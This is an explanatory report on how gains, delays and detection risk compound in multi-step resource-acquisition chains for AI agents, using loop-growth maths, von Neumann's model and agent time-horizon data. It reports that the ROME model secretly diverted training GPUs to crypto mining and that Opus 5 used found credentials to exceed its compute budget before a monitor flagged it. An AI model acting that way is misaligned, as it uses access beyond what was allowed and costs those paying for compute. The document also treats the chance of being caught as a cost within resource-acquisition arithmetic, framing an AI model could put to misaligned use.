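# Multi-step conversion chains in AI resource acquisition: how losses, delays and the risk of detection compound

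## Resources, conversions and chains

In writing on advanced AI, resource acquisition means gaining control of things that widen what an actor can do, such as computing power, money, equipment or labour. The actor, which may be an AI system working on its own or a company or government using one, seldom gets what it wants in a single step. A company that owns chips and wants a bigger data centre has to run models on the chips, sell their output, and spend the revenue on buildings and more chips. Each step loses something and takes time, and if the actor lacks permission for what it does, each step also risks detection. How these losses, delays and risks combine affects how quickly an actor with few resources can gain many.

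Compute, the resource closest to an AI system, is the processing capacity of chips. Buyers usually measure it in hours on a graphics processing unit (GPU), the kind of chip that runs most AI models. Running a model on compute produces AI labour, which is code, text, research or anything else that somebody might otherwise pay a person to produce. Money buys most other things. Hardware means the chips themselves, not rented hours on them. Physical equipment covers power supplies, robots and machine tools. Data are used to train models, and an actor can reuse the same data without using them up.

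Legal authority is the right to open a bank account, sign a contract or own a building. Actors rarely spend it, unlike the other resources on the list, but many transactions require it. In *Self-Sovereign Agent*, Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) study AI agents (programs that use a model to act over many steps) that could pay for their own operation. They note that such an agent has no identity as a natural person and would therefore struggle to use an ordinary bank. They expect it to depend on cryptocurrency wallets, which anyone who holds the key can control.

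### Why a system might want more

The usual reason for expecting AI systems to seek resources is that resources help with almost any goal. Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) uses "drives" to mean tendencies that a system will have unless something explicitly counteracts them. His *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) gives the example of a robot built only to win at chess. The robot needs compute to run, and money would buy it chess books and tutors, so it has a reason to seek both. It also has a reason to acquire them early, because it can then use them for longer and rivals cannot take them first. Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) extends the list to infrastructure, energy, skilled labour and social influence, and treats their usefulness as an empirical question.

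Nick Bostrom named this idea the instrumental convergence thesis. In a note to *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), he imagines an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. Even this agent could go on acquiring resources without limit, to keep checking that there really are 32, if acquiring them had no relevant downside. But conversions bring losses, delays and a risk of detection, and this report examines how large these are.

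An agent also may not pursue a resource just because it would be useful. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, observes that money would serve many of his own goals, but that he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends part of the thesis. He finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals, but proves that one often cannot rank an agent's options by power without knowing its final goals. He argues that the thesis predicts more for agents with a good chance of near-absolute power. It probably predicts little about something as small as renting a server. This dispute is about motives and doesn't affect the arithmetic of conversions, which is the same for a company that wants to grow and an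 agent whose operator told it to earn money.

### A loop of three conversions

Suppose somebody gives an AI agent $100 and tells it to keep itself running. The agent rents chips to run a model, the model does paid work, and the agent spends the pay on renting more chips. Each step that turns one resource into another is a *conversion*. Its *gain* is the amount of the new resource that one unit of the old one yields. Its *delay* is the time between spending a resource and being able to use what it bought. The figures below are invented, although $5 an hour is close to the real rental price of the newest chips.

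| Conversion | Gain | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Money into chip time | 0.2 chip-hours per dollar | negligible |
| Chip time into finished jobs | 2 jobs per chip-hour | 1 day |
| Finished jobs into money | 3 dollars per job | 14 days |

The agent rents 20 chip-hours with the $100, uses them to finish 40 jobs, and earns $120. A *chain* is a sequence of conversions that ends in a different resource than it started with, such as money into finished jobs. A *loop* returns to its starting resource, so the agent can run it again with the proceeds. The *loop gain* is the product of the gains, here 0.2 × 2 × 3 = 1.2, and the *loop time* is the sum of the delays, here 15 days. The stock grows with each pass if the loop gain is above 1 and shrinks if it is below 1.

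Qu and colleagues express the same threshold as a budget. An agent can fund itself when its expected revenue over some period at least equals its operating cost. They divide this cost into running the model, outside tools, cloud servers, transaction fees, and the waste from failed attempts and retries. Loop gain is revenue divided by operating cost, so their condition amounts to a loop gain of at least 1.

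People have already built loops of this kind. iLands, a platform that opened in July 2026, hosts agents that can sell services to pay for their own compute, and by late September it counted more than 81,000 active agents, according to Mint's *AI bots are flooding researchers with requests for data, money and collaboration* (2026). In Tedium's *The Worst Spam Emails* (2026), the writer Ernie Smith reports receiving more than a dozen sales pitches from these agents in three days, offering research for about $25. A post by the platform's founder, reproduced by Smith (2026), puts average spending at about 230 "tokens" a day. Roughly 1,000 of these platform units equal a dollar of compute, so the average agent spends about 23 cents a day, and a single $25 sale would cover more than three months, before any fees.

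Users, however, still buy about 80% of the tokens, according to a report in *Nature* relayed by Inc. Russia, and the founder's post adds that the company bears much of the compute cost itself. Such subsidies can keep a loop running for as long as somebody pays, even with a loop gain far below 1, so an agent's continued operation is poor evidence that it covers its own costs.

### Gains multiply and delays add

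Moderate losses add up quickly over several steps. If five conversions in a row each keep 80% of the value that enters them, 33% of the original value remains (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). If each keeps 95%, 77% remains. Raising just one step from 80% to 95% lifts the total only from 33% to 39%, and the gain is the same whichever step is improved, because the rates are multiplied together.

A loop shrinks with each pass if every step loses value, so at least one conversion has to create value. If four steps keep 80% each, the fifth must multiply value by 2.4 for the loop to break even; if the four keep 95%, a factor of 1.23 is enough. In the chip-renting loop, the model's work creates this value, because an hour of chip time costs $5 and yields two jobs worth $6. If any step has a gain of zero, the whole loop yields nothing, however well the other steps perform. This happens, for example, when no payment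 service will accept the agent as a customer.

With delays, which step improves matters a great deal. Doing the work in half a day instead of a day shortens the loop from 15 days to 14.5, while halving the payment term shortens it to 8. Running several batches at once puts more money into circulation, but each dollar still takes 15 days to come back.

An actor can often accept a smaller gain in return for a shorter delay. Suppose clients will pay on delivery in return for a 10% discount. The loop gain drops from 1.2 to 1.08, and the loop time drops from 15 days to one. After 15 days, the slow loop has turned $100 into $120, while the fast loop has turned it into about $317, provided that the actor can find enough extra jobs to absorb the money. In that case, the route with the smallest losses is the worse choice. The next section defines the growth rate of a loop, which makes this comparison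 exact.

The effect of delay can be far larger than this. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013), a report on whether AI could improve itself at an explosive pace, starts from the first human-made nuclear chain reaction, in Chicago in December 1942. Each neutron led on average to 1.0006 new ones, and the neutron level doubled every two minutes. If all the new neutrons had come out at once, the same factor would have doubled the level every tenth of a second. The reaction was slower because 0.6% of the neutrons came late, from the breakdown of short-lived fission products. Without those neutrons the factor was 0.9946, so the reaction could not grow without waiting for them, and this small share set the pace for the whole reaction. Yudkowsky says he is not arguing by analogy from uranium to AI, but the arithmetic holds for any feedback loop.

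### Units, prices and the number one

Changing the units can give the gain of a single conversion almost any value. Renting in the example yields 0.2 chip-hours per dollar, which is the same rate as 12 chip-minutes per dollar or 0.12 chip-minutes per cent. It is therefore meaningless to compare 0.2 chip-hours per dollar with 1, or to call it a worse conversion than $3 per job.

GPU rental prices don't measure how much AI work a dollar rents, because an hour on one chip is a different quantity of computing from an hour on another, and the listings behind a median price change from month to month. *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (Sarı, 2026) reports that the median price for the newest generation of GPUs rose from $2.12 an hour in October 2024 to $5.45 about two years later. A dollar that once rented 0.47 hours now rents 0.18, so the conversion from money to computing seems to have become much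 worse. For the oldest group of chips, the median fell from $1.77 to $1.06, so the same conversion seems to have improved. The research firm SemiAnalysis keeps separate indexes for three Nvidia chips, each in dollars per GPU-hour, according to its *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*.

The units cancel around a loop, since multiplying chip-hours per dollar by jobs per chip-hour and by dollars per job leaves a number without units. In cents and minutes, the example becomes 0.12 × 1/30 × 300, which is still 1.2. We can therefore compare a loop gain with 1, or with the loop gain of a quite different business.

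A statement such as "this step keeps 80% of the value" depends on the prices used to value the resources. In a chain from resource A through B to C, with gains g₁ and g₂ and prices a, b and c, the first step keeps a share g₁ × b/a of the value and the second keeps g₂ × c/b. Their product is g₁ × g₂ × c/a, which depends on the prices of A and C but not on the price of B. A chain from compute to political influence therefore has a percentage loss only if somebody can put a price on influence. A loop starts and ends with the same resource, so a equals c and the loop gain does not depend on prices chosen for valuation.

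This holds only while market prices stay constant. *ClawCoin* (2026), which proposes a currency tied to the cost of AI computing, notes that the same balance in ordinary money buys different amounts of work as the price of compute changes. If the rental price in the example rises from $5 to $6.25 during one pass, an agent that began with $100 ends with $120, a gain of 1.2. An agent that began with 20 chip-hours also ends with $120, but this now rents only 19.2 chip-hours, a gain of 0.96. Which figure matters depends on the resource the actor is trying to accumulate.

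### One-off targets and unauthorised steps

Some acquisitions need no loop. In *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) reproduces an e-mail whose sender claimed to be an autonomous AI agent. The sender said it had a wallet holding $4.75 and 24 hours to bring it to $10, without borrowing its operator's identity or forging documents. Even if the sender made the story up, it is a clear case of a one-off target, because a single gift of $5.25 would meet it. The operator had also supplied a server and a budget for the model, so the wallet could double while the operation as a whole lost money.

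A one-off chain can succeed despite losses that would make a loop fail. An actor that starts with a little over three times the value of its target can go through five conversions that each keep 80% of the value and still reach the target. In a loop, the same losses recur on every pass, and the gain may fall with repetition. The Greek outlet newmoney, in *Πράκτορες AI αναζητούν εργασία*, relays iLands' account of an agent called Pip, which found a $20 job after a Cambridge philosopher posted its e-mail on X, and then a $50 job describing what it is like to exist as an AI agent. The platform has tens of thousands of other agents, and they cannot all sell that description.

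Ways of acquiring resources also differ in whether the owner has agreed to their use. In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) model an agent whose actions use up and produce resources. They treat technology as a conversion, an action that replaces some resources with others and that the agent can take only if it has the right machines or techniques. They call a course of action a "cheap lunch" if it requires resources but does not permanently reduce them, such as building solar panels that later generate as much energy as went into them. They prove that an agent indifferent to what happens in a place does no worse by using its leftover resources to take a cheap lunch there. In their model, an agent also trades only as long as trade brings in more than taking resources by force or other means. However, the outcome of every action in the model is certain,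 so the agent never risks being caught.

*Let It Flow* (2025), a paper on the training of an agent model named ROME, reports that the model diverted GPUs meant for its training to cryptocurrency mining without being instructed to. The paper lists higher operating costs among the consequences. The model was converting compute that somebody else paid for into money, and this would have become a loop if the coins had been used to rent more chips. The team first learned of the behaviour from a routine security alert, according to SlashGear's *A Rogue AI Agent Started Mining Crypto, Which Left Scientists Concerned*.

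In *RSIGym* (2026), a test environment in which agents carry out AI research, the model Opus 5 found credentials that let it send requests to other models outside its allotted budget. It made 15 successful requests, worth about six cents at list prices. A second AI agent monitoring the run reported them, and the researchers stopped the run before Opus 5 had submitted anything. Opus 5 therefore lost the entire run over six cents of compute. An estimate of the gain from an unauthorised conversion leaves out this kind of loss if it ignores the chance of discovery, and it can be enormous because the actor pays nothing for the input.

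### What might set the pace

A single conversion rate could determine how fast resources accumulate if every route ran through the same step. For example, if all growth requires new chips and chips take a year to arrive, shortening the payment term by a day hardly matters.

The argument for focusing on the best route is that actors can choose which route to take. Yudkowsky writes that a rational agency buys resources where they are cheapest, invests where it expects the highest returns, and tries to get around obstacles. Uranium bricks don't adapt in this way when somebody pushes an absorbing rod into the pile. If an actor can switch routes, one bad conversion rate matters only if every alternative is also bad.

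Both answers may be wrong, because something outside the loop can limit growth. The agent in the worked example has a loop gain of 1.2 only while there are clients with jobs at $3, and no improvement in chip rental will produce more clients. An essential input may also be in short supply, or somebody may shut the operation down. The evidence needed to forecast growth depends on which of these explanations is right. If one conversion rate determines growth, a good price series for that conversion would be nearly enough. If growth depends on the best route, a forecast needs the gains and delays of every serious alternative, including those that nobody is using yet.

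## How fast a network of conversions can grow

The *growth rate* of a loop is the natural logarithm of its loop gain divided by its loop time, assuming the actor reinvests all the proceeds in the loop. In the earlier example, the growth rate is 1.2% a day with the slow-paying clients (ln 1.2 ÷ 15 ≈ 0.012) and 7.7% a day with those who pay on delivery (ln 1.08 ÷ 1 ≈ 0.077). The doubling time is ln 2 (about 0.693) divided by the growth rate, which comes to 57 days with the slow payers and 9 days with the prompt ones.

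The growth rate involves a logarithm because each pass multiplies the stock. A loop with gain G and loop time T makes t/T passes in time t, so the stock grows by a factor of G^(t/T). This equals e^(rt) when r = ln G ÷ T. The continuous rate r is slightly lower than the ordinary percentage increase. For example, a stock with r = 6.6% a month is 6.8% larger after a month.

### Renting or buying

Suppose an actor sells the work of AI models and can either rent or buy the compute it needs. Compute that would cost $1 to rent produces work with a list price of $1.50, and the actor collects 80% of that price after commissions, discounts and unpaid bills. Renting costs 5% in fees. Buying chips gives $2.50 worth of compute per dollar, but the chips take a year to arrive. Real chips provide their compute over several years, but in this example all of it becomes available on delivery. The figures are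 again invented.

| Conversion | Gain | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Money into compute, by renting | 0.95 | none |
| Money into compute, by buying chips | 2.5 | 12 months |
| Compute into finished work | 1.5 | 1 month |
| Finished work into money | 0.8 | 1 month |

The renting loop has a gain of 0.95 × 1.5 × 0.8 = 1.14 and takes 2 months, so it grows at 6.6% a month and doubles the actor's money in 10.6 months. The buying loop has a gain of 2.5 × 1.5 × 0.8 = 3 and takes 14 months, so it grows at 7.8% a month and doubles the money in 8.8 months. Buying grows the money faster, although each pass takes seven times as long.

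A faster loop can also outgrow one with a larger gain. Blanco and González (2026), in *Optimization of Kinetic-Stoichiometric Growth Bounds over Autocatalytic Subnetworks*, compare two chemical reactions that make more of their own ingredient. In one, a molecule turns into three at a rate of 0.3 per unit of time. In the other, a molecule turns into two at a rate of 1. When a molecule turns into m, growth is (m − 1) × rate. This formula has no logarithm because molecules react at random moments, and those that react early start multiplying at once. The tripling reaction therefore grows at 0.6 per unit of time and the doubling reaction at 1, and the doubling reaction stays ahead as long as its rate is above 0.6. Existing methods for identifying self-amplifying reactions are based only on amplification, so they would select the tripling reaction.

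Comparing two loops doesn't show whether the actor could do better by mixing them, for example by spending half its money on renting and the rest on buying. That requires a theory of the whole network.

### Von Neumann's growth model

The mathematician John von Neumann presented such a theory at Princeton in 1932, and it was published in German later that decade and then in English. *A Model of General Economic Equilibrium* (von Neumann, 1945) describes an economy that produces goods from one another, where a good may help produce the goods it is made from. The model consists of a list of goods and a list of processes. Each process uses up fixed amounts of some goods and, one unit of time later, yields fixed amounts of others.

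Running a data centre for a month could be one such process. It would take in chips, electricity and maintenance work, and yield compute and the same chips, now a month older. Von Neumann lists durable equipment as both an input and an output, and counts each stage of wear as a different good. He splits a process that lasts longer than one unit of time into several steps joined by intermediate goods. A year's wait for chips becomes twelve monthly steps, with "chips due in three months" as one of the intermediate goods.

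A process can run at any scale, and doubling all its inputs doubles all its outputs. Let process i use up aᵢⱼ of good j and yield bᵢⱼ of it, and let xᵢ be the scale at which it runs. All stocks can then grow together by a factor α in each unit of time if, for every good j,

α × Σᵢ aᵢⱼxᵢ ≤ Σᵢ bᵢⱼxᵢ.

The left side is the amount of good j that the processes will need in the next period, when they all run at α times their present scale. The right side is the amount they produce in this period. For a given mix of processes, the highest possible α is therefore the lowest ratio of output to input among the goods. The maximum growth of the economy is the highest α that any mix can reach. De Martino, Marinari and Romualdi (2012), in *Von Neumann's growth model*, point out that many processes are typically idle at this maximum.

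Von Neumann then adds prices and a rate of interest. In equilibrium, no process earns more than the interest on the cost of its inputs, and nobody runs a process that earns less. Any good in excess supply has a price of zero. He proved that such an equilibrium always exists and that its interest factor equals α, the highest expansion rate the technology allows.

The equality lets us check any claim about maximum growth. Suppose we can find positive prices at which no process returns more than 8% a month. Then the total value of the stocks at those prices can't rise by more than 8% a month, whatever mix of processes the actor runs. Finding one such set of prices therefore rules out every faster plan that uses only the listed processes, including plans nobody has thought of.

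### Why the best loop sets the limit

The model becomes much simpler if every process has one input and one output. Each process is then a single conversion that turns one unit of some good u into g units of another good v after a delay d. If yᵤ and yᵥ are their prices, the conversion returns no more than a growth rate r when

g × yᵥ ≤ e^(rd) × yᵤ,

or, in logarithms, ln g ≤ rd + ln yᵤ − ln yᵥ.

Adding these inequalities around a loop cancels all the prices, because the price of each good enters once with a plus sign, where the loop spends the good, and once with a minus sign, where the loop produces it. This leaves the condition that the logarithm of the loop gain is at most r times the loop time. No value of r below the growth rate of the best loop can satisfy this condition for every loop. When r equals that growth rate, suitable prices exist by a standard theorem on networks, which *Improved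 Algorithms for Computing the Cycle of Minimum Cost-to-Time Ratio* (Bringmann, Hansen and Krinninger, 2017) uses. The fastest possible growth rate of the network therefore equals the growth rate of its best loop, and no mixture of loops can exceed it.

In the renting and buying example, compute that rents for $1 is priced at $1.03, and work with a list price of $1 is priced at 74 cents. At these prices, buying chips, doing the work and selling it each return 7.8% a month. Renting immediately turns a dollar into compute worth 97 cents. An actor that splits its money between the two routes therefore grows more slowly than one that only buys.

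Having only one output per process matters as much as having only one input. If a process yields two useful goods, the loops that pass through it can grow faster together than any of them would alone.

In a network where every conversion takes the same time, the loop that grows fastest is the one with the highest geometric mean of its gains. Brânzei, Mehta and Nisan (2018), in *Universal Growth in Production Economies*, give an example with two producers. Producer A makes 0.99 units of its own good from each unit of that good, but only 0.1 units from each unit of B's. Producer B also makes 0.99 units from each unit of its own good, but 10.2 from each unit of A's. If both keep what they make, both stocks shrink by 1% each round. If they swap everything, the stocks grow by 2% every two rounds, since 10.2 × 0.1 = 1.02. All growth depends on the conversion with the lowest gain, 0.1, and B can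 stop the growth by holding back as little as 2% of its output.

An economy can end up growing at the rate of its best loop without a planner. This happens under one market rule that Brânzei and colleagues analyse, in which each producer divides its spending among goods in proportion to how much each good contributed to its output in the previous round. Producers need to know only their own production and the bids on each good. The gap between producers on the best loop and everybody else widens without limit, even though some of the others also grow. The total stays within a constant factor of what perfect planning could achieve. That factor doesn't change the long-run growth rate, but it could leave an actor well short of a target at any particular date.

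### Searching for the best loop

The number of loops rises steeply with the number of resources. Ten resources, each directly convertible into every other, form more than 1.1 million loops. The method computer scientists use to find profitable circles of currency trades can find the best loop without listing them all.

In *Why negative edge weights?*, a note for students, Hadzilacos (2023) explains how to find the best way to change one currency into another. A trader can change Canadian dollars into pounds in many ways, such as directly or through yuan, euros and rupees, and the final rate is the product of the rates along the way. Route-planning methods find the path with the smallest total distance, but the trader wants the largest product. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and inverting each rate turns the largest result into the smallest. Each exchange then has a "length"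 of ln(1/rate), and the shortest path between two currencies gives the best final rate.

An exchange with a rate above 1 has a negative length. Dijkstra's algorithm, a common method for finding shortest paths, can fail when lengths are negative, but others such as the Bellman–Ford algorithm can handle them. A loop with a negative total length leaves the trader with more of the original currency than at the start, which traders call arbitrage. The renting loop makes money because its lengths, 0.051 for renting, −0.405 for doing the work and 0.223 for selling it, add up to −0.131. A program by the computer scientists Sedgewick and Wayne reads a table of exchange rates and either finds an arbitrage loop or reports that there is none, rounding errors aside.

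The same method finds the best chain for a one-off target, such as turning money into chips with the smallest loss, if the actor can't reach a profitable loop on the way. If the actor can reach one, there is no best chain, because another pass around the loop would always leave more to convert at the end. The best choice then depends on how much time the actor has.

Currency trades take almost no time, so a trader looking for arbitrage only needs to know whether some loop has a gain above 1. To account for delays, we need to find the loop with the highest log gain per unit of time. This is the maximum cycle ratio problem, which comes from shipping. *Finding a Cycle in a Graph with Minimum Cost to Time Ratio* (Dantzig, Blattner and Rao, 1967) applied it to routing ships. A cargo ship earns a profit and spends days on each leg of its tour, and *Finding a Cycle with Maximum Profit-to-Time Ratio*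 (Chu, 1994) explains that the best tour is the one with the most profit per day. Replacing profit with the logarithm of the gain gives the growth problem.

*Finding Minimum Cost to Time Ratio Cycles with Small Integral Transit Times* (Hartmann and Orlin, 1993) describes Eugene Lawler's method of guessing the highest growth rate and narrowing it down. For a guess of r, the method adds r times the delay to the length of every conversion and looks for a loop whose total length is negative. Such a loop grows faster than r. With a guess of 7% a month, the renting loop has a length of 0.14 − 0.131 = 0.009, but the buying loop has a length of 0.98 − 1.099 = −0.119, so the answer is above 7%. With a guess of 8%, both lengths are positive, so the answer is below 8%. Halving the interval a few more times gives 7.8%. For the network of ten resources, each guess takes a computer on the order of a thousand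 steps, so anybody who knows the gains and delays can easily find the best loop.

### How much one conversion can matter

Both loops include selling finished work. If the actor finds better clients and collects 90% of the list price instead of 80%, the renting loop's gain rises from 1.14 to 1.28, and its growth rate nearly doubles, from 6.6% to 12.4% a month, enough to double the money in 5.6 months. The buying loop's growth rate rises only from 7.8% to 8.7% a month, which doubles the money in 8.0 months. The same improvement in sales therefore makes renting the faster-growing loop.

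This is because the renting loop barely breaks even. Of every $1.14 that comes back, $1 replaces what went in, so a small improvement in any gain is large compared with the 14 cents of profit. A 1% increase in any one of a loop's gains raises its growth rate by about 1 ÷ ln G percent, where G is the loop gain. This percentage, which economists call an elasticity, is 7.6 for the renting loop and 0.9 for the buying loop.

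Losses matter just as much when the margin is thin. If the actor collects 70% of the list price, the renting loop has a gain just below 1, so the money slowly shrinks. The buying loop still grows at 6.9% a month, and would stop growing only if the actor collected less than 27% of the list price.

A shorter delay can also change which loop is best. If clients paid on completion, both loops would be one month shorter. This would halve the renting loop's time and double its growth rate to 13.1%, while the buying loop's growth rate would rise to 8.5%.

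Improving a conversion that is not on the best loop may not raise the network's maximum growth rate. In the original example, cutting the rental fee from 5% to 3% raises the growth rate of the renting loop to 7.6%, but the network's maximum stays at 7.8%, the rate of the buying loop. Cutting the fee to 2% raises the renting loop's rate to 8.1%, which makes it the best loop and sets the new maximum.

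Growth can therefore depend on both the best route and a single conversion rate. With constant gains, the best loop always sets the growth rate, but one conversion can determine which loop is best. If the best loop has a gain close to 1, that conversion can also account for most of the change in growth. A loop with a gain of 3 is much less sensitive, so a forecaster could get one of its gains wrong by 10% without much harm.

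### Deadlines

Growth rates describe growth over many passes, and an actor may not have time for many. The sender of the e-mail that Schneier reproduced claimed to have 24 hours. Suppose the actor in the example starts with $100, collects 80% of the list price and needs as much money as possible after 12 months. Renting allows six passes, which turn the $100 into $219. If the actor buys chips instead, they arrive just as the 12 months end, and it has no money.

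| Deadline | Renting only | Buying only | Buying, with renting in the time left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | $219 | nothing yet | – |
| 14 months | $250 | $300 | $300 |
| 18 months | $325 | $300 | $390 |
| 26 months | $549 | $300 | $658 |
| 28 months | $626 | $900 | $900 |

The figures for buying alone assume that the actor leaves its money idle when there is no time for another full pass. As a result, buying alone brings in less than renting alone at some deadlines, even some that are several years away. It always brings in more only when the deadline is at least 70 months away, because its faster growth (7.8% a month, against 6.6% for renting) takes that long to outweigh the idle months.

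The actor does better by combining the loops, buying chips as often as time allows and renting during the remaining months. The rule that no mixture can beat the best loop still holds, because it concerns the growth rate over unlimited time. For long deadlines, the best plan follows the best loop for all but a limited time. Economists have proved similar results, known as turnpike theorems, for much larger models. The name compares the best loop to a motorway that is worth a detour on a long journey but not on a short one. De Martino and colleagues explain that, under these theorems, optimal paths essentially coincide with von Neumann's path of fastest expansion.

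The best choice also depends on which resource the actor needs at the deadline. An actor that needs compute after 12 months and has no use for money gets more by buying chips at the start, because $100 then brings $250 worth of compute just in time. Renting six times and then spending the resulting $219 on more rental would bring only about $209 worth.

Another disadvantage of a long loop is that it depends on prices a year or more ahead. Hadzilacos warns currency traders that rates can change partway through a sequence of trades and turn an expected profit into a loss. The oldest chips in Sarı's index lost about 40% of their value in two years. If compute lost 40% of its value while the actor waited for delivery, the gain from buying chips would drop from 2.5 to 1.5. With the other gains unchanged, the buying loop would then grow at only 4.2% a month. An actor that rents could react to the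 fall after two months.

### When gains fall with scale

We have so far assumed that the gains stay the same however much the actor converts. Von Neumann assumes this too, along with unlimited supplies of labour and natural resources. De Martino and colleagues note that his model therefore leaves out saturation. An actor that keeps selling more work will eventually have to cut its prices, take on worse clients or spend more on finding new ones.

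Suppose the actor collects 90% of the list price at first, and this share falls by a twentieth each time its sales double. Renting is the better loop until sales have grown a little more than threefold, when the share is down to about 82.5% and buying becomes better. At 29 times the original sales, the share reaches 70% and renting no longer makes a profit. The buying loop would remain profitable until sales had doubled almost 24 times, to about 14 million times their original level, though no real market would follow the same rule for so long. The renting loop stops growing first because its margin is thin, which is also why it was so responsive to better prices.

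The best loop for a small actor can therefore be the wrong one for a large actor in the same market. Evidence that an agent with $100 doubles its money every few months is a poor guide to what would happen with $100 million. An agent's first clients are also likely to be the easiest to find, so early growth rates will tend to be higher than later ones.

Scale can also limit a single route. Suppose the actor collects 90% of the list price in the renting loop, but can put in only $1,000 at a time before it runs out of chips to rent at the usual price. The loop then yields about $280 every two months, however much money the actor has. If the actor has $1,000, this is growth of 12.4% a month. If it has $10,000, the other $9,000 has to go elsewhere, and the buying loop, at 8.7% a month, becomes its main source of growth. A large actor should therefore compare routes by the gain on the next dollar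 it spends, which can be much lower than the average gain on the dollars already spent on that route. It will often use several routes at once, each up to the point where the next dollar would grow faster on another.

### When a process needs several inputs

The argument for the best loop also relies on the assumption that each conversion has a single input. Data centres need both chips and electricity, and more of one cannot make up for having none of the other. Brânzei and colleagues study goods that can replace each other, and contrast this with von Neumann's original model, in which a process needs all its inputs in fixed proportions.

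A hypothetical company runs sites that each use up one chip and one unit of power per period. Each site earns enough to buy either three chips or three units of power. If the company starts with 100 of each, it grows fastest by spending the earnings of half its sites on chips and the other half on power. It then has 150 of each, so its stocks grow by a factor of 1.5 per period. Spending everything on chips would give it 300 chips but no power to run them.

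Now suppose that chips become ten times cheaper, so that a site can earn 30 of them. The company shifts most of its sites to earning power, and its growth factor rises from 1.5 to only 2.7, whereas in a loop with single inputs, a tenfold increase in one gain would make the loop gain ten times as large. No matter how cheap chips become, the factor can never reach 3, because power would triple in a period only if every site earned power and none earned chips. Power has become the *bottleneck*, a necessary input whose scarcity limits output however plentiful the others are.

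If the company can't obtain more power, for example because the local grid has no capacity left, growth stops when all the available power is in use. Switching to another chip supplier, a cheaper source of money or a shorter payment term makes no difference, since every loop that ends in more compute includes a process that needs power. Von Neumann's assumption of unlimited natural resources excludes this case.

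The company can still look for a different process, such as using chips that do the same work with half the power, which would let it double its output from the same supply. But that gain happens only once, so the company would have to keep finding others to keep growing. A new source of power would help more, because it would change how fast the supply of the scarce input can grow.

The benefit of alternative processes depends on how many there are. De Martino and colleagues describe calculations for large random economies, in which every process uses and produces every good in random amounts and, on average, yields as much as it takes in. Such an economy can grow only if it has more processes than goods, and with fewer it shrinks even under the best mix of processes. Adding processes raises the growth rate considerably at first, but much less once there are many. Growth is also faster when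 the processes differ more from each other. Real economies are not random. Most real processes also use only a few goods, but related calculations with few inputs and outputs per process gave similar results.

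## How AI success rates fall as tasks get longer

The gains used so far were averages, which don't show how failures are distributed. If an agent takes on 40 separate jobs and fails at four of them, it loses a tenth of its income, and the chip-renting loop continues with a gain of 1.08 instead of 1.2. If a single job has 40 steps that must all succeed, the same failure rate leaves a 1.5% chance of being paid (0.9⁴⁰ ≈ 0.015). A chain of conversions is more like the 40-step job, since a conversion that fails leaves nothing for the next one to use. Which chains an AI agent can complete on its own therefore depends on how quickly its success rate falls as tasks get longer.

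### The half-life model

In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord reanalysed data from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, and suggested a very simple rule for how success rates fall as tasks get longer. METR gives agents software tasks and measures each task's length by how long a human expert needs to complete it. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which METR predicts that the agent will succeed half the time.

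Ord's proposal is that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of human working time, however far it has already got. Its chance of completing a task of length t is then

S(t) = 2^(−t/h),

where h is its 50% horizon. Radioactive atoms decay by the same formula, so h is the agent's half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent that completes half of all one-hour tasks would complete 25% of two-hour tasks and 6% of four-hour tasks. It makes no difference how somebody divides up the work, because one 60-minute task is exactly as risky as six 10-minute tasks that all have to succeed. To find the success rate of a whole chain, we would only need to add up the human time of its steps.

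The formula also gives the horizon for any other level of reliability. The 80% horizon is ln 0.8 ÷ ln 0.5 = 0.32 times the 50% horizon. The 90% horizon is about a seventh of the 50% horizon and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. Each additional nine of reliability (99.9%, 99.99% and so on) divides the horizon by ten. Ord took the good fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks, that failing any one of them can fail the whole task, and that agents were not very good at recovering from their mistakes.

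### Measured horizons

Ord checked the 0.32 figure against Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in METR's original data, and found a ratio of 0.25, which he considered close enough given the noise. Most later models have ratios further from 0.32.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-life model | – | – | 0.32 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 min | 15 min | 0.25 |
| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 25 min | 0.18 |
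| Claude Opus 4.5 (original suite) | 4 h 49 min | 27 min | 0.09 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | at least 16 h | 3 h 06 min | at most 0.19 |

The figures are METR's, and *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) quotes the 80% horizon for GPT-5. With a half-life of 4 hours 49 minutes, Opus 4.5 should have managed tasks of about 93 minutes at 80% reliability, more than three times the length METR measured. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), which introduced these horizons, had already found a similar gap in other models, with 80% horizons four to six times shorter than the 50% ones.

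The 50% horizons of the newest models are very uncertain because METR's suite has few tasks long enough for these models to fail. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR warns on its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. The ratio for Mythos Preview is therefore only an upper limit.

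In November 2026, METR published a larger update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026). It added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review. Some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but the models did worse on tasks that require judgement than on coding.

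### Hard tasks and long tasks

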